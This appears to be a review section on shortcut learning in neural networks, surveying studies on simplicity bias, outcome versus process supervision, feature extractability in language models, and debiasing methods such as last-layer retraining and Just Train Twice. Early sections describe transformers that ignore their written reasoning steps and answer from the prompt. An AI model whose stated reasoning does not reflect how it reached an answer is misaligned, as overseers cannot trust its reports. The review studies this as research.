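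| Prompt noise ε₁ | Reasoning noise ε₂ | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Answers from the written step |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Almost uniform guessing when the prompt and step disagree |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | Answers from the prompt, ignoring the step |

In the last case, skipping the step is statistically correct. When the prompt and the written step imply different answers, the prompt's answer is right about 91% of the time and the step's about 8%. The model first learned to use the step, which gave about 90% accuracy, and later switched to the prompt, which gave about 99%.

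This order resembles the one Qiu and colleagues found, where networks learned a simple shortcut before a more accurate core feature. Here, however, the simpler procedure is the faithful one, so simplicity bias favours the intended behaviour, and longer training can remove that behaviour. Even without noise, when both procedures were perfectly accurate, the model relied on the simpler expression, and it still did so when Wang and colleagues put that expression first.

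When the prompt was harder, with three operations instead of two, the model tolerated more reasoning noise before it skipped the step. A five-layer model switched to skipping much sooner than a three-layer one. The timing and the final behaviour also varied between training sets generated with different random seeds.

### Cues that suggest the answer

Wang and colleagues also used problems of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38, with addition replacing subtraction in some problems. They treated c = 0, 2 or 19 as a cue that the answer was probably 0. With ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.1, replacing the intermediate result d changed the model's answer less often on problems with these cues than on the full test set. They concluded that the cues made the model more likely to skip the written step.

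But the measure is biased on these problems. If c = 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is, so even a model that follows every step will give the same answer after d changes. Averaged over the three cue values, a faithful model would keep its answer 52% of the time, compared with 8% on the full test set. The other measure has a similar problem, because an incorrect d can still lead to the correct answer. The difference between the test sets is therefore weak evidence that the cues caused unfaithful reasoning. Also, c = 2 is a poor cue, since it gives an answer of 0 only about 5% of the time.

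*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) tested a simpler cue in a language model that reasons with internal vectors instead of written words. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct 75% of the time, the model chose C in about 70% of its wrong answers, up from about 30%. Some of this reliance is statistically justified, because C is the best guess on such training data when the model does not know the answer.

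### Rewarding only the final answer

Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, which strengthens responses that earn a reward. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision also rewards correct intermediate steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome supervision favours reasoning shortcuts. Their argument has four premises:

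1. Each problem contains a core feature C, the reasoning that leads to the answer, and a shortcut feature S, a superficial pattern.
2. In training, C gives no further information about the reward once S is known.
3. S takes far fewer examples to learn than C.
4. Among solutions that earn similar rewards, training favours the one that is easier to learn.

They conclude that training tends towards a representation Z that depends only on the shortcut S. Such a representation contains no information about the reasoning C beyond what S already provides, which is written I(Z; C | S) = 0.

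The second premise implies that a model using only the shortcut can get nearly the full reward. The conclusion that training will produce this model also requires the third and fourth premises. Chen and colleagues assume that shortcuts are easier to optimize and do not derive this from the training process. They acknowledge that the argument weakens when the shortcut is hard to learn or the reasoning is simple. The noiseless arithmetic task is one such case, because following the written step is easier than skipping it.

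The second premise is also a strong assumption. If the shortcut gives the wrong answer to some training problems, the core reasoning can earn additional reward, much as minority examples in image datasets provide a signal for the core feature.

In a second theorem, the shortcut works for a share η of problem types, and the minimum average error on the others is δ. A model that relies only on the shortcut then has an error of at least (1 − η)δ, however many examples it is trained on. More examples of the same types do not help, but examples that expose the shortcut's failures could. A third theorem is that process supervision rules out the shortcut, assuming the shortcut cannot produce valid intermediate steps.

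Chen and colleagues tested models on 472 mathematics problems and on altered versions with new rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They treated familiar arithmetic rules as the shortcut and the ability to apply the new rule as the core feature. The table gives accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Model | Supervision | Standard problems | Altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 |
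| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8 | 36.8 |

Process supervision clearly helped the models apply the new rules. But the models had already learned the familiar rules in pretraining, and the comparison does not include the models before either kind of supervision, so the results do not show that outcome supervision created the reliance on those rules. The experiment also does not measure how hard each feature was to learn, so it does not test the third premise.

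### When final-answer rewards teach reasoning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that final-answer rewards can also teach step-by-step reasoning. In its task, the model receives two chains of n points and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can reliably solve this in one step. A one-step shortcut therefore cannot earn the full reward, and the second premise of Chen and colleagues' argument does not hold for it.

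Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer linear transformer learns to follow the chain point by point if enough training problems start near the end, with training time that grows with n². If all the problems start far from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. On long chains, the untrained model almost always makes a random jump before reaching the end, after which it has a 50% chance of being right, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were useful.

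The proof assumes exact gradients, training of only the attention weights, and a starting model that is already slightly biased toward moving forward. In an experiment on arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems raised this to 96.2%. A mixture without the hardest third of the difficulty levels still gave 91.6%.

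*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) found that transformers can learn an intermediate rule from later results, without direct supervision. Gray trained small transformers to predict how rows of binary cells change over time, but withheld the correct outputs for 8 of the 32 input patterns. Models that predicted four steps recovered the missing outputs with 96.7% accuracy, because mistakes on those outputs caused errors in later steps. Models that predicted one step scored 63.1%, about the same as always giving the more common output. However, the four-step models reached only 65.5% when they rounded each prediction before using it for the next step. The method therefore depended on a more detailed training signal than a final-answer reward provides.

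### Does ease of extraction predict use?

Pretrained language models already represent many features before fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model is more likely to use the features that are easier to extract. They measured ease of extraction with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. MDL is low when a classifier quickly learns to identify the feature.

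Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets in which models had to recognize grammatical sentences. In one example, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. The shortcut matched the label in all of the initial 2,000 training sentences (p = 1). They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of these sentences with counterexamples, in which the shortcut appeared in an ungrammatical sentence.

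The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed to reach near-perfect performance. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned to use it even at p = 1. This agrees with the decodability experiments on image networks, where the features that were easiest to decode before training usually remained the easiest to decode afterward.

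Lovering and colleagues say that their results do not establish causation. The two measurements are also closely related. They calculated MDL by training all the model's weights to recognize a feature, so the score partly measures how quickly fine-tuning can learn that feature. For the core feature, the model had to separate ordinary grammatical sentences from the same kind of counterexamples that they later added to the training data.

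In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text when the prompt contained the core feature and negative text otherwise. In one task, the core feature was a film rating above 6 out of 10 and the shortcut was the word "review". The model needed 5% counterexamples to stop following the shortcut in this task, 1% in a task with an easier core feature, and 50% in one with a harder core feature.

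A model could ignore the shortcut without having learned the core feature. Results were mixed on prompts that contained the core feature without the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. In the hardest task, the model seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training failed to produce a good policy, so the results cover only successful runs.

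### What has been tested in language models

The evidence covers some predictions from vision and toy models much better than others:

| Prediction | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Models favour features that are easier to extract | Correlations in BERT, T5 and GPT-2 |
| Harder core features require more counterexamples | Supported in the same models |
| Larger pretrained models rely less on shortcuts | Mostly supported, with exceptions |
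| Varied layouts favour a general copying procedure | Tested in transformers with one and three layers |
| Noisy reasoning leads models to skip steps | Tested in transformers with three and five layers |
| The core feature's training signal shrinks in proportion to 4p(1 − p) | Not tested in these studies |
| Geometric skew causes reliance on the shortcut | Not tested in these studies |

*Think Twice* (2023) found that question-answering models with more parameters and pretraining data generally relied less on shortcuts, although RoBERTa-Large was an exception for one shortcut. Training on many tasks did not reliably reduce this reliance. It did so in Flan-T5, almost to the human level, but T0, which was also trained on many tasks, relied on shortcuts more than models fine-tuned on biased data.

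Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, analysed how fine-tuning changed the weights of three language models. On CivilComments, removing the weaker singular components of the change reduced the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five, with an accuracy loss of less than two percentage points. The shortcut therefore seemed to depend on weak components, whereas in the kernel theories it often lies along a strong one. These results do not directly conflict, because the experiments concern changes to the weights and the theories concern patterns in the kernel.

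*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that it is also unclear how to apply extractability to in-context learning. A model's weights do not change when it learns from a prompt, so theories about which feature the gradients favour do not directly predict which feature the model will use.

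## How the theory fares against natural data and debiasing methods

Debiasing methods aim to make a network rely less on a shortcut. Each method assumes something about what standard training does, so how well it works is evidence about the theories. Last-layer retraining helps only if the network has learned the core feature but doesn't use it. Just Train Twice helps most if networks learn the shortcut before the core feature.

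### Core features that networks learn but do not use

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, then retrained the last layer on validation data with the same number of examples from each group. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so any improvement must have come from features they already represented.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Group DRO (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it needs a group label for every training example. The other two debiasing methods use group labels only for validation data.

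| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining only the last layer did about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then tested whether group DRO teaches a network better features. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, the network from standard training scored 91.1% and the network from group DRO scored 90.0%. On all six datasets in the paper, no robust training method beat standard training by more than one or two points after retraining. Group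 DRO therefore seems to change how the last layer weights features, not which features the network represents.

The same distinction applies to weight decay. On CelebA, training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

Qiu and colleagues attributed the gain from retraining to smaller last-layer weights on the neurons that encode the shortcut, relative to the weights on those that encode the core feature. They also improved results greatly by retraining on the original, unbalanced training data with a strong penalty on the weights, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that separate, balanced data worked much better.

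### How much pretraining contributes

Waterbirds is weaker evidence for this view than the table suggests. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network on Waterbirds first. Most of the bird features therefore came from pretraining. With a larger network, pretrained on a bigger image collection whose classes include many of the same birds, the two figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive, even after retraining.

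CelebA provides better evidence. Training on it improved the retrained accuracy of every network tested, and a network that started from random weights came much closer to the pretrained ones.

The stacked images give the cleanest test, because the networks trained on them had no pretraining. At p = 0.95 and p = 0.99, Kirichenko and colleagues could decode the core feature from these networks almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut could recognize it. At p = 1, they could not do this for photographs. This fits the theories in which even a few minority examples preserve some training signal for the core feature.

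Ordinary accuracy was a good guide to what networks represent. Across dozens of architectures and pretraining methods, Izmailov and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly in line with average accuracy before it. The exception was a set of chest X-rays in which the shortcut is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Retraining often brought little improvement on these images. The networks may already have given the drain a suitable weight, so a network does not necessarily rely too much on a known correlation in its data.

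### Neurons that mix the two features

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, while none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

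| Group | Standard training | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

The group that was originally worst improved by 21 points, but a different group then became the worst, at 77.7%. It is also unclear how much the standard network relied on the patch. Adding a patch to malignant images made almost no difference to its accuracy, so many of its errors may instead have occurred because malignant images were rare, making up 12% of the training data.

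After retraining, both classes were easier to classify with a patch than without one. One possible reason is that every patch on a malignant image was pasted and every patch on a benign image was real. If the network could tell pasted patches from real ones, the retraining data contained a new shortcut.

Le and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image activated individual neurons. Some neurons responded only to the lesion and others only to the patch. A third kind responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when one was present. Retraining kept some of these neurons, and changing the weight on one changes the influence of both features. Core and shortcut features therefore do not always occupy separate subnetworks, although the evidence is limited to a few examples and the researchers warn that activation maps can be inaccurate.

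### Just Train Twice and the early shortcut phase

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use the fact that a network learns the shortcut first to find minority examples without group labels. They train one network for a limited time, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and then train a second network on data in which each of these examples appears several times. If the first network has learned only the shortcut, the misclassified examples will be those from the minority groups.

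The method raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, but the misclassified examples were not simply the minority. On Waterbirds, the published figures imply this composition:

| Group | Share of training data | Share of misclassified set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

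More than half of the misclassified images came from a majority group, waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that class imbalance is responsible, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But when the researchers replaced every misclassified image with another from the same group, accuracy fell by less than one point. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, which also reduces a class imbalance unrelated to the shortcut.

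The length of the first network's training also matters. On Waterbirds, the second network did well if the first had trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse otherwise. When Liu and colleagues chose all the settings by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than they got from carefully tuned standard training. A separate shortcut phase may exist in these datasets, but finding it required some group labels. On Waterbirds, only 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set.

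Training on Qiu and colleagues' staircase data has no such phase. Networks learn parts of both features at the same time, so their early mistakes do not isolate the minority. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the examples the method selected and the true minority, dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The overlap stayed below 0.5 for the staircases and for a harder set of stacked images, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

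The lack of improvement is stronger evidence than the low overlap. Low overlap alone would not prove that the method must fail, because the Waterbirds figures imply an overlap of only about 0.3. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks make the method look more general than it is, because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the core features.

### Simple features take up more of the representation

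Retraining experiments show whether a linear layer can extract a feature, but not how prominent the feature is. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to compute two unrelated features and give each through a separate output, so they needed both. One feature was the value of a single bit, and the other was the parity of four different bits.

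A four-layer network learned both an easy and a hard feature perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer (how much the layer's values differ between inputs). The two directions with the most variance separated inputs only by the easy feature. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

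Part of the gap comes from learning order, since training on the hard feature first narrowed but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the reverse", and these leave different intermediate results in the hidden layer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the feature's four input bits.

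*Representation biases* (2025) cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. These biases could matter for shortcuts because a penalty on the last layer's weights favours directions with high variance, as Holstege and colleagues' whitening experiments suggest. A simple shortcut could then dominate a network's output even if the network also computed the core feature without error. The experiment with bits does not test this, since neither feature was a shortcut for the other.

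### Texture and shape in ImageNet networks

The best-known example from natural images is texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues reported in 2018 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture, while people use shape. On their test images, which pair the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21.4%, meaning that about four in five of the answers that match either cue match the texture.

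Kirichenko and colleagues found that the last layer accounts for part of this preference. When they retrained that layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures replaced by image processing, shape bias rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The ImageNet network therefore represented some shape information that it didn't use, but retraining the last layer raised shape bias only about a fifth as much as training the whole network did. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0% to 65.1%.

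Burgert and colleagues object to the design of the 2018 test. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up more of the image. Participants answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, which may have prompted them to choose by shape. Wolff and Wolff's masking experiment supports the objection about backgrounds.

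Burgert and colleagues also showed the images from their experiment to 20 people. When shuffling disrupted local shape, people kept 76% of their original accuracy, compared with 28% for the standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the standard model's weakness came largely from its training procedure.

The ranking of cues also depended on the type of data. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, and those for medical images relied most on colour. Networks for satellite images relied more on texture than the other two groups did. These results are evidence against a fixed preference for texture in convolutional networks. However, a ResNet-50 had classified most of the test photographs with especially high confidence, so they may not represent ImageNet as a whole. Jiang and colleagues' objection that shuffling does more damage than smoothing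 still applies.

A theory of availability cannot settle the dispute yet, because researchers have not agreed on where local shape ends and texture begins. It is also unclear whether texture is a shortcut in ImageNet, because it helps identify new images from the same dataset.

### Failures without a correlated shortcut

Most of the theories involve two features that both predict the label. A network can also learn to depend on a feature that is unrelated to the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (2024) analyses this failure in two-layer ReLU networks.

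For example, suppose a background feature has the same positive average in both classes. In a linear model at the start of training, positive examples push the feature's weight up and negative examples push it down by the same amount, so the weight barely moves. But if a ReLU neuron has become active only on positive examples, the negative ones no longer affect its weights. The upward push remains, and the neuron learns the background along with the core feature. Its output will then change if backgrounds change in deployment. Balancing the groups cannot prevent this, because the background is already unrelated to the label.

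Unequal difficulty between groups causes another kind of failure. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) built tasks from two equal-sized groups, with no correlation between group and label. In one task, the network had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group.

Researchers measured the accuracy gap between an easy group and a harder one, first with a separate network for each group and then with one network for both. The gap in the shared network was 1.19 ± 0.12 times the gap from separate training for a ResNet-18, and 0.84 ± 0.04 times for LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network. A 20-point gap in separate training would become about 24 points in the ResNet-18 and 17 in LeNet. LeNet may not have favoured the easy group because its accuracy was low overall. In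 the ResNet-18, the ratio was highest early in training, as expected from simplicity bias, and approached 1 as the network became wider.

Bell and Sagun found a similar effect in age classification from photographs of faces. They gave each racial group, as labelled by annotators, the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. A ResNet-18 trained on all the groups together was least accurate on faces labelled as Black. The accuracy gap between this group and all but one of the others was larger than when a separate model was trained on each group. Adding more images of Black people reduced the gap, even though it made the dataset unbalanced. Correlation strength cannot explain these disparities, because group membership did not predict the label.

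### Forcing networks off their dominant directions

If simplicity bias concentrates a network's weights in a few strong directions, blocking those directions should make it learn something else. David Yunis's 2026 doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tests this idea. After training a network, Yunis finds the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. He then trains a new network from scratch, removing any part of its weights and updates that lies along those directions, and repeats this for many rounds.

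On MNIST-CIFAR with p = 1, the first network classified images entirely by the digit. Its strongest first-layer directions detected digits and barely responded to the photograph. Later networks increasingly used the photograph, and in the last rounds, swapping in a photograph of the other class caused errors on more than 60% of images. The digit matched the label in every training example, and Yunis did not specify which half of the image the method should avoid. This is strong evidence that the digit's dominance in the weights was keeping the network from using the photograph. But ordinary validation errors increased over the rounds, and someone who did not know the intended feature would not know when to stop.

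The method did not scale well. Yunis trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images and tested how useful their combined features were for classifying images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Networks | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network four times as wide | 25.1 ± 0.6 |
| Group with different random starting weights | 29.8 ± 0.4 |
| Group with blocked directions | 30.4 ± 0.3 |
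| Group with a penalty on similar representations | 35.7 ± 0.3 |

Blocking directions in weight space gave no clear gain over using different random starting weights. Yunis suggests that the networks relearned the same features in rearranged form, since perpendicular weight vectors can still lead to equivalent computations. Penalizing similar internal representations worked better on images, but neither this penalty nor several others clearly helped small language models. The transfer tests contained no known shortcut, so they measure the variety of features rather than robustness to a shortcut.

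### Predicting a shortcut before training

No one seems to have systematically counted how often researchers have used a theory to identify a shortcut before anyone trained a network on the data. In controlled experiments, researchers usually choose the shortcut themselves. In well-known medical examples, they discovered the shortcut by studying trained networks. Such shortcuts include hospital-specific metal markers in chest X-rays, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe, and surgical markings on skin, which Le and colleagues mention.

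Some theories have made a more limited prediction by ranking two or more candidate features that researchers name. Lovering and colleagues' measure of how easily a language model can extract each feature correlated with the number of counterexamples the model needed. Hermann and Lampinen's measurements of untrained networks gave the right order for colour, shape and texture. But in Lim and colleagues' experiment with smaller birds, the network still came to rely on the background, even though the background had lower availability than the true label.

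Availability is hard to measure in natural images partly because it depends on the network as well as the data. Bell and Sagun compared how difficult the same pairs of image classes were for different models, and the rankings agreed only partly. The distance between the average images of two classes explained just 6% of the variation in difficulty. Pretraining can also reverse which of two features is more available, so a measurement made with one set of starting weights may not apply to another.

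Changing an image to measure a feature's availability can also remove evidence about the image's class, as blurring or covering a background does. Measuring availability inside a network avoids this problem but requires a label for the feature in every image. Researchers can supply these labels for backgrounds or coloured patches because they already suspect them of being shortcuts, but they can't label a shortcut that nobody has noticed.
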